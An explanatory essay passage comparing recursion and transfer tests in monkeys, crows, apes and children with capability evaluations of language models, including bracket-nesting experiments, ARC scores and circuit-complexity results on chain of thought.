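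Practice on similar tasks is harder to exclude. ARC Prize reported that the version of o3 it tested on the original grids in December 2024 had trained on 75% of the public training tasks. The model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. The rules allowed this training, since Chollet had published those tasks for that purpose. A developer can also generate thousands of new puzzles in the same style. Like Harlow's monkeys at problem 344, a model with such practice may have a real skill that works on unseen problems, but only on problems of one type.

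The pigeon researchers could separate practice from ability because they knew how many pictures each bird had seen. Developers seldom publish the equivalent figure for a model. An evaluator could partly make up for this by training an older and a newer model on the same practice games, adding more in steps, and recording how many each needs to reach a fixed score on unseen games. If the older model reaches that score after more practice, the two differ in how efficiently they learn. If no amount of practice gets it there, a difference in kind becomes more plausible.

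Part of the score also depends on the set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 30 points from the adapted version, so its 100% can't be compared directly with the March scores, because a fair comparison needs equal elicitation, as explained earlier. The ranking of models also depends on the set-up. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, above Astra's standard score but below its adapted one. The standard scores are the better guide to what changed between March and November. They show a very large gain in eight months, but scores from two dates can't show whether the gain came in one step or many.

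### How new is new enough?

No fixed distance from the training material separates a new kind of ability from an old one, so people can keep disputing the results of transfer tests. A sceptic can dismiss any success by saying that the new problems were too similar to the old ones, and a defender can dismiss any failure by saying that they were too different.

Animal studies show how hard it is to judge how far a new problem is from the one already learned. In *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains*, Falcone, Bevacqua and colleagues (2013) taught two rhesus monkeys to choose a different object from the one they had chosen last. The monkeys then had to apply the rule to places on the screen instead of objects. Both did so in the first session, although the change looks large because the brain processes objects and places along partly separate pathways. Falcone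 and colleagues also describe baboons that had learned to match relations between coloured items but failed when the experimenters put a gap between the items, which hardly changes the problem for a person. Great apes that had learned to get food past one trap failed on another that worked on the same principle.

The distance that matters is how different the new problem is for the learner. That depends on how the learner represents the problem, which is what the test was meant to find out. Swapping b and m is a small change for someone who thinks of the altered alphabet as an ordered list, but it makes every string containing b or m a new problem for a solver that has memorised which letters follow which.

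Chollet's 2019 paper offers a measure that does not depend on human impressions. Take the shortest program that solves the test, and suppose the learner already has the shortest program that solves the training tasks. The difficulty of the transfer is the share of the test program that still has to be written:

difficulty = (length of the test program, given the training program) / (length of the test program alone)

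A value near 0 means the training solution already covers the test, and a value near 1 means that solution hardly helps. No one can calculate this value for a language model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program and the training tasks would include most of the public internet. The scale from 0 to 1 also has no threshold at which a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind.

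Evaluators can still learn a good deal by testing systems on problems at several distances from the training data. For arithmetic, they might use new sums of the trained length, longer sums, and sums in base 8. For brackets, they might use new symbols, then deeper nesting. A system that memorised its training sums should fail even on new sums of the trained length. A system that carries digits should manage those and the longer sums, but may do badly in base 8 until someone tells it when to carry. Two systems that lose accuracy at the same rate may differ only in degree, while two that fail at different kinds of change have probably learned different things, even if their average scores are equal.

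## Recursion tests with monkeys, crows and apes

Most transfer tests have no agreed point at which a larger difference becomes a difference in kind. Recursion comes closest to having one, because there is a proof that one type of machine cannot handle unlimited recursion, however large the machine is. A recursive procedure puts an item inside another of the same type, and can then repeat the step. For example, "The letter arrived" can take a second clause in the middle to become "The letter the lawyer wrote arrived", and then a third to become "The letter the lawyer the bank hired wrote arrived". Linguists call this centre embedding. Each subject has its own verb, and the pairs nest like the brackets in ( [ ] ).

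### Finite-state machines and stacks

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads one symbol at a time, and each symbol determines which state it moves to from its current one. To check nested brackets of two types, it needs a separate state for every sequence of open brackets it might have to store. For nesting up to three deep there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 such sequences, so the machine needs 15 states, plus one to record an error. It fails at the fourth level. Another 16 states would let it handle the fourth level but not the fifth, and however many states are added, it still fails one level beyond the depth they cover.

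A machine with a stack does not have this limit. A stack is a memory where the last item to go on is the first to come off. The machine puts each open bracket on the stack. When it reads a closing bracket, it takes off the top item and checks that the two match. For ( [ ] ) it stores ( and then [, matches ] with [, and then matches ) with (. For ( [ ) ] it reads ) while [ is on top, so it rejects the string. Counting is enough only when there is one type of bracket. The counter in the earlier calculator example could not tell these two strings apart, because both have the right number of each bracket.

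The proof applies to machines whose stack can grow without limit, and no animal has such a stack. People lose track of nested sentences after two or three levels. A test on a living subject therefore can't show that the subject handles unlimited depth, but it can show whether the subject closes the most recently opened pair first, and whether it does so with items it has not seen together before.

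Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, proposed that recursion is the only part of language unique to humans. They distinguished the broad language faculty, which includes hearing, speech and concepts, from the narrow system that builds sentences, and proposed that the narrow system consists only of recursion. They advised researchers to look for recursion outside communication, in how animals deal with numbers, navigation and social relations. When critics objected, Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky called the idea a "plausible, testable hypothesis" in *Evolution of Language Faculty*.

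Hauser and colleagues knew that such claims have a poor record. People hear speech sounds as belonging to sharply separate categories, for example, and scientists once thought this was a special human adaptation to speech. Then they found the same effect in chinchillas, macaques and birds. Hauser and colleagues also noted that a qualitative gap between living species could have evolved through gradual changes in their ancestors. Adler's rainbow with the bars across it illustrates the same situation.

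### A first test that counting could solve

Fitch and Hauser (2004) tested the idea on cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. They made strings of syllables in which a woman spoke the A syllables and a man spoke the B syllables. Ten tamarins heard strings that alternated, such as ABAB, which a finite-state machine can produce. Another ten heard strings of the form AⁿBⁿ, n A syllables followed by n B syllables, as in AABB or AAABBB. If n has no upper limit, a finite-state machine can't check these strings, because it can't store a count of A syllables that grows without limit.

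The monkeys heard 60 strings in random order for 20 minutes one evening. The next morning the experimenters played eight new strings to each monkey and recorded whether it looked towards the loudspeaker, since an unexpected pattern should attract more attention. Tamarins that had heard alternating strings looked towards it for 72% of the strings that broke the pattern and 34% of those that kept it. Tamarins that had heard AⁿBⁿ strings looked for 29% of the strings that broke the pattern and 31% of those that kept it, so they showed no sign of noticing the pattern. University students heard the same strings for less than three minutes and then judged new ones with 93% accuracy for the alternating pattern and 85% for AⁿBⁿ.

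However, the AⁿBⁿ strings did not require nesting. Fitch and Hauser picked the syllables at random, so no B syllable belonged to a particular A syllable. They acknowledged that a listener could succeed by counting. Even counting was unnecessary, because every incorrect string in this half of the test alternated between the voices. A student could tell AAABBB from ABABAB by noticing that the voice changed only once in AAABBB.

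Other psychologists later gave each A syllable a B partner and included test strings that broke the pairing. Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, report that people in these experiments did not notice the broken pairs. The students' success in 2004 was therefore no evidence of recursion, so the tamarins' failure on the same strings was no evidence that they lacked it. Adults who understand nested clauses in their own language had also failed a real test of nesting after listening briefly, so a monkey's failure after 20 minutes is weak evidence of what monkeys can learn. In 2008, three years after the first of these experiments, Penn and colleagues still cited the tamarin result to support a break between human and animal minds.

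### Two bracket lists and a third

Ferrigno, Cantlon, Piantadosi and colleagues designed a test in which each item had a partner and the subject produced the whole sequence. Four pictures of brackets appeared at random places on a touchscreen, and the subject had to touch them in a fixed order. All subjects learned two lists, { } and { [ ] }. Partners had the same colour and shape, and each closing bracket had a border around it.

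Learning these lists doesn't prove that a subject grasps nesting, since it could memorise each one as four arbitrary pictures. To test for nesting, the experimenters mixed in a third set made of the two inner pairs, which had never appeared together. They rewarded any order so that the subject got no hint about which answer they wanted. Three simple strategies lead to different answers.

| What the subject does | Answers on the new set |
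|---|---|
| Closes the most recently opened pair first | Nested: ( [ ] ) or [ ] |
| Puts each bracket roughly where it came in training | Nested and crossed equally often, as in ( [ ] ) and ( [ ) ] |
| Follows each bracket with its neighbour from training | Chained: [ ] or [ ] |

The second strategy gives a mixture because both open brackets had been second in their lists and both closing brackets third. A subject that remembers only these positions will put the open brackets first but has no reason to put the closing brackets in the matching order.

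The subjects were 10 American students, 50 American children aged three to five, 37 adults from the Tsimane' people of Bolivia and three rhesus macaques. Most of the Tsimane' had little schooling, so familiarity with written brackets could not explain their answers. The last row of the table shows the monkeys' results on a second test, which they took after further training.

| Group | Trials | Nested | Crossed | Nested as a share of nested and crossed |
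|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 240 | 224 | at most 16 | at least 93% |
| Tsimane' adults | 251 | 157 | 56 | 74% |
| US children | 500 | 217 | 84 | 72% |
| Monkeys, first test | 180 | 47 | 50 | 48% |
| Monkeys, after two more lists | 200 | 49 | 19 | 72% |

Of the 24 possible orders, two are nested, two crossed and two chained, so a subject that touched the brackets at random would nest on about 8% of trials. The monkeys nested on 26% in the first test, but they crossed just as often, as expected if they relied on memory for position. Beating chance therefore doesn't show that they can nest. They had learned the task well enough, since they still got 68% of the training lists right during the test, compared with 60% for the children.

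To test whether the monkeys lacked the capacity or had seen too few examples, the experimenters trained the same animals on two more lists with new brackets and the same structure, then gave them another transfer set. Nested answers were no more common than before, at just under 25% of trials, but crossed answers fell from 28% to less than 10%. Horatio now gave 26 nested answers and 9 crossed ones, and Beyoncé gave 22 and 6. Coltrane gave a nested answer on only one of his 50 trials and chained on 33, touching each bracket and then its partner.

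In a third experiment the monkeys met 30 sets of new brackets. On the first five trials of each set, any order earned a reward. After that, only nested orders did, until the monkey was reliably correct and moved on to the next set. The experimenters analysed only the first five trials. Beyoncé gave 34 nested answers and 16 crossed ones, a result at least that good would happen less than 1% of the time if she were choosing between the two at random. The other two monkeys gave roughly equal numbers of each. One success out of three is enough to refute the claim that no monkey can do this, but it doesn't show how common the ability is. Beyoncé had also earned rewards for nesting on set after set, much as Harlow's monkeys had for choosing the right object, so her result shows what a monkey can learn to do rather than what it does unprompted.

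### Estimating which strategy each subject used

About half of the monkeys' answers were not nested, crossed or chained. Such an answer could be a mistake by a subject that was trying to nest, or the result of another strategy. To distinguish the two, Ferrigno and colleagues used a Bayesian model, which gives each possible explanation a starting probability and then revises it using the data. They included 12 strategies, each with a starting probability of one in 12, and gave every subject an error rate. In the model, a subject that made an error touched one of the other three brackets at random instead of the one it intended.

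Two invented subjects that each nest on 60 of 100 trials show why the wrong answers matter. The first spreads its other 40 answers over many different orders, as random slips would, so the model would estimate a high error rate and that this subject was trying to nest on more than 60 trials. The second gives a crossed answer on all of the other 40 trials. Random slips would almost never produce that result, so the model would estimate that this subject had switched between two strategies.

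The estimated probability of using the nested strategy was 82% for American adults, 41% for Tsimane' adults, 27% for American children and 22% for monkeys. The range of plausible values for the monkeys, from 12% to 34%, overlaps almost completely with the children's. But Ferrigno and colleagues took the human figures from the first test and the monkeys' from the second, so the children had learned two lists and the monkeys four. The monkeys also varied widely. Beyoncé's estimate was 48%, higher than two-thirds of the human subjects', while Coltrane's was close to zero.

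By the model's estimate, the monkeys also slipped more often, making at least one slip on 24% of trials, compared with 14% for the children. Without slips, the predicted gap in nesting between the two groups would shrink from 17 percentage points to 10. Part of the difference in scores therefore came from how reliably the subjects carried out their strategies, which is a difference of degree.

Ferrigno and colleagues suspect that working memory limits nesting. Among 25 children, those who could repeat longer strings of digits nested more often, while age made almost no difference. This fits Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory that capacity separates humans from other animals, but digit memory explained only 17% of the variation among the children, and the result was of borderline statistical significance.

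### Mirror sequences

The bracket test used at most two pairs. Two years earlier, *Production of Supra-regular Spatial Sequences by Macaque Monkeys* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2018) had reported longer nested sequences from two macaques. Two or three of six positions on a screen lit up in turn, and the monkey had to touch them in reverse order. The sequence ABC followed by CBA is nested because the first item pairs with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. A monkey guessing a three-position sequence would succeed once in 120 trials on average.

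Both monkeys mastered this and then reversed sequences of four positions, longer than any in their training. One also managed five. They still succeeded when the experimenters rearranged the positions into a pyramid, a line or a random pattern. In a final version, one monkey saw a single position and had to touch the next two clockwise, then return through all three. Jiang and colleagues concluded that monkeys can use something like a stack, storing positions in order and retrieving the latest one first.

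A simpler kind of memory could produce much the same behaviour. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) argues that in most animals each stimulus leaves a trace that fades within seconds or minutes, with no separate record of the order, so the most recent trace is the strongest. A monkey that always touched the position with the strongest remaining trace would reverse the sequence without a stack. It would tend to swap positions that had lit up close together, and the macaques tended to make this kind of mistake. Their accuracy also declined towards the end of a four-item answer, where the traces would be oldest. But the same monkeys had learned to repeat sequences in the original order when a different cue appeared, which would have required starting with the faintest trace.

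Children learned the mirror task far faster than the monkeys. Most five- and six-year-olds needed only five demonstrations, while the monkeys had received between 10,000 and 25,000 training trials and still got only about 60% of four-item sequences right. The children did worst on the third of four positions and recovered on the fourth, as if they had stored the sequence as two groups of two. The monkeys showed no such grouping. Both species could reverse a sequence, but they seem to have remembered it in different ways. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people may be unique in how quickly they learn such structures and in the method they use, rather than in being able to learn them.

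*Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar* supports the first half of this. Baboons also learned a mirror pattern, again much more slowly than people, but they did not learn a pattern whose second half repeats the first in the same order. A machine with a single stack can't process the repeated pattern, because the first item stored must come out first. According to the paper, success with one kind of nested pattern doesn't guarantee success with others.

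### Crows and a simpler explanation

Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, gave the bracket test to two carrion crows. After learning two lists, the crows gave 80 nested answers, 38 crossed ones and 17 chained ones on 212 trials. Nested answers made up 68% of the nested and crossed total, close to the children's 72% and well above the monkeys' 48% at the same stage. Liao and colleagues concluded that crows, like people, can work out the structure from a few examples. However, although the crows had learned only two lists, they had practised them over many trials. They had never done a sequence task before and needed more practice than the monkeys did.

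Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot replied in 2023 that ordinary associative learning could explain the result. Lind and Jon-And, who agree with them, set out the argument one peck at a time:

1. In training, the brackets with borders always came last, so the crow learns not to start with them. On the new set it pecks the two open brackets first, say ( and then [.
2. In training, ] always came straight after [, so the crow pecks ] next.
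3. The crow has learned not to peck the same bracket twice, so only ) is left.

The answer is nested, although the crow has no rule about nesting. The design can't rule this out, because its three types of answer only separate subjects that use position alone from those that use neighbours alone. A subject that uses position for the first two pecks and neighbours for the third will appear to nest. The monkeys' brackets had the same borders, so the explanation also covers their second test. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, one of Jiang's co-authors, had already suggested in Science News' *Monkeys may share a key grammar-related skill with humans* that remembered order might explain the monkeys' answers. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Chomsky also doubted that either bracket study had shown recursion.

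Ferrigno and colleagues tested new brackets because they had foreseen the combined strategy. Beyoncé could not have learned which new brackets were neighbours, but she could still see which ones had borders and which ones matched. She could have produced her answers by habitually touching the two plain brackets, then the partner of the one she had just touched, then whatever was left. With two pairs, this habit gives the same order as a stack. A third pair would distinguish the habit from a stack, because after closing the innermost pair the subject has to remember which of the other two it opened last.

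Liao and colleagues used three pairs in their last experiment. The crows learned two six-bracket lists and then saw new combinations of the pairs. Only six of the 720 possible orders are fully nested, so random pecking would succeed less than 1% of the time. The crows produced a fully nested order on 579 of 1,343 trials, or 43%, and almost never gave a crossed answer. They nested on 65% of trials when every pair kept its depth from training, a result that memory for position could explain. The figure fell to 31% when two of the pairs came from the same depth, so that remembered positions conflicted.

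Liao and colleagues regard the 31% as their best evidence. They argue that for some combinations, such as both outer pairs with one middle pair, training on the long lists gave the crows no neighbouring brackets to follow. But they had built the long lists from brackets the crows already knew. In the first experiment, the crows had learned to peck a pink pair inside a purple one. In the last, pink was a middle pair and purple an outer one. A crow that saw purple, pink and blue pairs together could produce a sequence nested three deep by pecking the blue open bracket, going through the old purple and pink list from memory, and finishing with the remaining blue bracket.

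This doesn't prove that the crows did so, and they may well have used different strategies on different combinations. But it does mean that 31% should be compared with the score of a crow that relies only on positions and every pair of neighbours it has learned, rather than with 1%. A cleaner experiment would use brackets without borders, never let partners follow each other in training, and add a level of nesting in the test. Liao and colleagues chose not to test deeper nesting than the crows had practised, on the grounds that even children find it hard to generalise that way.

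### Rhythms within rhythms

The laboratory studies show at most what animals can learn from people. In *Recursive self-embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans* (2024), Lameira, Hardus and colleagues looked for recursion in sounds that apes make without training. They analysed 66 long calls, the loud calls of adult male orangutans, from ten animals in Borneo. A long call consists of pulses about 1.7 seconds apart. Some pulses break up into a rapid series of shorter sounds, which come in several types.

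To measure how even the rhythm was, the researchers divided each interval between sounds by the sum of that interval and the next:

rhythm ratio = t₁ / (t₁ + t₂)

Equal intervals give a ratio of 0.5. The most common ratio was 0.493 for the full pulses and between 0.495 and 0.502 for three types of short sound, so the calls contain a regular fast beat inside a regular slow one. *Third-order self-embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans* (De Gregorio and Gamba, 2025) describes three nested levels of this kind in the alarm calls of female orangutans in Sumatra.

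Lameira and colleagues define recursion as placing a pattern inside a similar pattern, and the calls fit that definition. They considered whether the two rhythms could be a by-product of the body, just as a vibrating string also produces higher notes. If so, the fast beat should divide the slow one into a small whole number of parts, but the ratio was about 1 to 22. They also argue that separate processes running side by side would interfere with each other and make the slow beat less regular, which they did not find.

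These arguments support the view that the calls have two levels of organisation, but they don't show that an orangutan needs a stack to produce them. A clock ticks regularly within minutes that pass regularly within hours, yet it has a fixed number of levels and never has to match one tick with another. Similarly, an early sound in a long call doesn't determine a later one in the way that an open bracket requires a closing one. A machine with a limited number of states could produce the whole pattern using one slow timer and a few fast ones, and a third level of timing would extend it to the Sumatran calls. Nested rhythm is therefore recursion in a broad sense, but not in the sense that separates the two types of machine. Lameira and colleagues present it as a possible precursor of recursion in language, not as the same thing.

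The case would be stronger if the number of levels in the calls varied freely, or if a call's opening predicted its ending no matter what came between.

### Word and call combinations in apes

Combining two meaningful signals is simpler than nesting. For a study published in *Science* in 2025, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend recorded hundreds of calls from wild bonobos and noted what was happening each time. They used these notes to estimate the meaning of every call and two-call combination. The meanings of several combinations depended on the meanings of their parts, and in some of these one call appeared to modify the other. But a sequence of two calls is too short to contain one pair inside another, and an animal could learn every such combination separately. The findings are evidence that bonobos combine meanings, but they don't show whether bonobos can nest them.

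Attempts to teach apes a human language gave researchers longer sequences to study. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his team taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and recorded more than 19,000 of his combinations. Nim tended to put some signs in particular places, such as "more" at the start, which at first looked like grammar. But his combinations did not grow longer on average, as a child's sentences do. His longest, a request for an orange, had 16 signs but only five different ones, repeated in varying order. When Terrace's team studied video recordings, they found that most of Nim's signing followed prompts from his teachers and often copied them, so the teachers had supplied part of the performance, as Clever Hans's questioners had. *Evolution of affixation rules* describes attempts to get animals to produce simplified languages as having "largely failed".

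Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues tested what an ape could understand rather than what it could produce. They gave 660 spoken requests to Kanzi, a bonobo who communicated by pointing to lexigrams, and to Alia, a two-year-old girl. Many were odd enough that Kanzi couldn't have guessed what to do from habit. He carried out about 72% of all the requests correctly, and Alia carried out about 66%.

In *Dendrophobia in Bonobo Comprehension of Spoken English* (2017), the linguist Robert Truswell reanalysed the published record of their answers and found a difference that the total scores did not show. Alia did about as well on requests that joined two nouns with "and", such as a request to fetch two named objects, as she did on the rest. Kanzi succeeded on only about a fifth of them, and often dealt with just one of the two objects. He could handle two nouns in other requests, such as those to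 put one thing into another, so he was able to remember both. Truswell argues that Kanzi linked each noun directly to the verb and could not treat "the milk and the dog" as one unit. If so, he also could not put one such unit inside another.

The conclusion is tentative because there were fewer than 20 of these requests and Kanzi is one animal. His difficulty might also have been specific to the word "and". Still, the comparison is better evidence about nesting than the 72% or the length of his sentences, because the easy and hard requests had the same number of nouns and differed mainly in how the nouns were combined.

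### Wrong answers and amount of exposure

The bracket experiments show what an evaluator misses by recording only correct answers. The share of nested answers, the correct ones, hardly changed between the monkeys' first and second tests, so a graph of accuracy would have looked almost flat. But the crossed answers show that at least two of the monkeys had stopped relying on position alone. To detect such a change, an evaluator has to work out in advance which wrong answers each strategy would produce. Rey and Fagot add in their reply that these strategies must include combinations of simple ones, and that the test needs at least one item that the best of these combinations gets wrong.

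The amount of exposure matters as much as the scoring. If Ferrigno and colleagues had stopped after two lists, they would have found a clear difference between species and an obvious but mistaken explanation for it. Macphail's objection applies to any such failure, so an experimenter should test at several levels of exposure and report the highest level at which the subject still failed.

After two lists, the children and the monkeys were using different methods, so at that point they differed in kind. Monkeys may still be able to learn the children's method. If Beyoncé did learn it, her own method changed in kind, but the species differ in how much exposure they need, which is a difference of degree. Coltrane's record is harder to classify. After the second pair of lists, he chained most of his answers. By the end of the experiments with new brackets, he had given 56 nested answers and 50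 crossed ones, so he had learned to touch the open brackets first but not to match the closing ones. He had practised on 30 new sets by then, at an average of 157 trials each, and nobody knows whether another 30 would have been enough.

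## Recursion in language models

Much as in the monkey experiments, researchers first reported that language models failed tests of nesting, and a later study traced much of the failure to how little practice the models had received. But because theorists know a language model's design exactly, they can also prove things about it that nobody can prove about a monkey.

### A failure that a short prompt reversed

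In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are rusty", the singular "holds" must agree with "man" and the plural "are" with "keys", so one noun-verb pair is nested inside the other. Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, on nested sentences. The models were nearly perfect when the inner noun and verb were close together, but their accuracy fell below chance when three words, such as "near the cabinet", were added between them. Guessing between singular and plural would be right half the time, so something in the sentence, most likely another noun, must have drawn the models towards the wrong form.

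In "Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?", Andrew Lampinen questioned the comparison with people because the human participants had received instructions and practice but the models had not. A short prompt containing examples changed the result in the models' favour. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that, according to Lampinen, even trained people were near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures. An experimenter who scored only those first answers might have wrongly concluded that people can't nest clauses.

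Only the prompt had changed, so the models already had most of the ability. These models are now several generations old, and the episode is useful mainly as another example of unequal test conditions.

### Drawing the tree

Linguists have also asked models to analyse recursive sentences, which is harder than completing them. The latest version of *Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023), from February 2025, covers GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The researchers wrote 30 new recursive sentences. For each one, a model had to name the type of recursion, draw the sentence's structure as a tree and add another layer of recursion. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the answers by majority vote.

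All four models did reasonably well at naming the type and adding a layer, with scores between 53% and 100%. But o1 drew 87% of the trees correctly, while the others drew about 36% correctly. One test sentence was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented." To add a layer, o1 changed the inner part to "the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote", which is correct, although the writer is now a philosopher Nietzsche admired rather than Nietzsche himself.

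The 87% score covers 30 sentences, not all of them centre-embedded. Some contained only chains of adjectives, such as "unidentified flying objects", which a finite-state machine can produce, and the centre-embedded ones had at most two levels. Most people can also nest clauses without being able to draw syntax trees, which is a linguist's skill. The scores imply that each of the older models correctly extended some sentences whose trees it got wrong, so an incorrect tree is weak evidence that a model can't nest clauses.

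Beguš and colleagues suspect that o1 did better because of its written working, which researchers call a chain of thought. But o1 was also trained differently from the other models, so their experiment can't confirm this. The theory of computation gives an independent reason to expect written working to matter.

### What a model can compute in one pass

Each time a transformer produces a token, the text so far passes through its layers once. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions and does a short calculation. A longer text adds calculations that run in parallel, but the fixed number of layers limits how many can run one after another.

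Theorists compare a transformer answering in one pass to a circuit, a network of gates that combine yes-or-no inputs. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input, using a reasonable number of gates, including majority-vote gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that such a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of digits in the model's internal numbers grows at most slowly with the length of the text.

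Checking nested brackets is one of those problems, although it requires a stack in a machine that reads one symbol at a time. A circuit can do it in three stages:

1. At every position, count the brackets opened so far and subtract those closed, which gives the depth. It must never fall below zero and must end at zero.
2. For each closing bracket, find the most recent opening bracket at the same depth.
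3. Check that the two are of the same type.

Every position can do this at once, so deeper nesting adds no stages. Kolaitis and Sengupta's (2026) survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, reports that transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if their layers can grow wider with the input.

A task that needs no stack may be harder for transformers than one that does. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each instruction moves three of them round in a circle, so that each takes the next one's place. The cups can end up in 60 different orders, so a finite-state machine with 60 states can follow any number of instructions. Nobody knows how to find the final order in a fixed number of parallel stages without using an enormous number of gates. The task is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, where the number of stages may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer's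 limits therefore don't match the distinction between finite-state machines and stack machines, on which the animal experiments were based.

The cup task becomes easy when the model writes down the new order after each instruction, because each step then depends only on the previous order and the next instruction. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what a model can compute with different numbers of steps, given an input of n symbols.

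| Written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can, and nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

The positive results in the table assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. They show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

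### What is proved and what is assumed

Written steps provably help models that store each number with a fixed number of digits, as real models do. One pass through such a model stays within AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. These circuits can't tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and they can't count brackets to unlimited depth. A model can solve the first problem by writing "odd" or "even" after each symbol, since it then only has to update its last word. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits Li and colleagues with the general proof that written steps let fixed-precision models solve problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

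If the numbers may gain digits, one pass can't solve the cup task unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the claim that these classes differ as widely believed but unproven. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as open whether TC⁰ equals even the much larger class P.

Another open question is whether about n steps are enough to recognise every pattern that a stack machine can. Merrill and Sabharwal show that this would require a parsing method that takes little more than n² time. The best known method takes about as long as multiplying two n-by-n matrices. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that an AI-generated proof has fixed the exponent for matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4, so this method can't reach n², though a different one might. The other recent proofs that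 Aaronson lists, as of 25 November 2026, do not separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved a more general separation that no longer depends on any assumption. For any budget of at least n steps, a slightly larger budget solves strictly more problems. The proof starts from known ways of converting a transformer into an ordinary program and back. These conversions are inefficient, and by themselves show only that n⁹ steps solve more problems than n steps. The next step is to assume, for contradiction, that n^1.01 steps are no better than n. Padding inputs with blank symbols then shows that n^1.02 steps would be no better either, nor n^1.04, and so on. After ten doublings of the excess over 1, the exponent has passed 9, which contradicts the starting result.

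A model with n steps can do anything it could do in one pass, so one pass must also be weaker than n^1.01 steps. The theorem guarantees that some problem can be solved in n^1.01 steps but not in one pass, but it doesn't show that the cup task is such a problem.

These results describe two ways of running a model with the same parameters. The written text works like the memory of the second calculator described earlier, which grew with the length of the expression. If a new model is allowed to write out its working and an old one must answer immediately, comparing them may reveal a difference in computational class unrelated to what either model learned.

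### Erasing the written steps

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on a version of the cup task in which each instruction could be any of the 60 rearrangements. The researchers trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 instructions. Models that wrote the order after every instruction solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased this working before the final answer, accuracy fell to about 2%, the level of guessing. Models trained to answer without working succeeded only on short lists. Extra layers let them handle longer lists but did not remove the limit, just as extra states do not remove the limit of a finite-state machine.

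He and colleagues also tested openly available reasoning models on two sets of competition maths problems. Erasing the working lowered their scores by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower scores, while shuffling its individual tokens lowered them as much as erasing it did. These results are weaker evidence, because nobody knows how well a model could do on those problems in one pass. A model trained to rely on its working may also do badly without it for reasons unrelated to computational class.

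### The finite-memory objection

The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length. But language models, like animals, have finite memory, and every test has a maximum nesting depth. Up to that depth, a large enough table of answers can do as well as a stack.

Suppose a string opens n brackets, each of one of three types, and then closes them all. The opening half determines the closing half, so there are 3ⁿ correct strings of depth n. A lookup table has to store all of these strings, while a stack only has to store the brackets that are still open.

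| Depth | Correct strings | Binary digits needed to store the open brackets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 16 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 32 |
| 30 | about 206 trillion | 48 |

A large model could easily hold the table for depth 10, so its size can't rule out a table at the depths people usually test, but its training data can. A model trained on 10,000 strings of depth 20 has seen about one in 350,000 of the possible strings, so its success on new ones can't come from recall.

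A model could still pass a test on nested bracket strings by comparing mirrored positions, because the strings have the same mirror pattern as the macaques' sequences. An evaluator can block this shortcut by mixing nested pairs with neighbouring ones, as in ( [ ] { } ), a correct string that the mirror rule rejects.

A stack with room for 20 brackets is technically a finite-state machine with about 5.2 billion states. Using a stack still differs from learning those states separately, because the stack applies the same rule at every level and needs room for only one more item to go a level deeper. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) likewise accepts that transformers can handle nesting up to a fixed depth, and asks whether a trained model generalises beyond the depths and sentence templates in its training data.

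### How accuracy falls with depth

A model that has stored answers up to depth 5 should do well up to that depth and fail at depth 6. A model that applies a rule but closes 5% of pairs wrongly should decline gradually, from 77% accuracy at depth 5 to 74% at depth 6 and 60% at depth 10. A model with a limited stack also drops suddenly, but at a depth set by the stack's capacity, which may differ from the maximum depth in training.

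The most detailed measurements on English sentences come from Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*. They wrote 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses and 9,720 questions about who did what. Half the sentences were plausible, and the rest paired nouns with implausible actions, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", so that general knowledge would not help.

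Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. Its accuracy on the easiest questions was as follows.

| Nested clauses | Plausible, no written reasoning | Implausible, no written reasoning | Implausible, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 93% |
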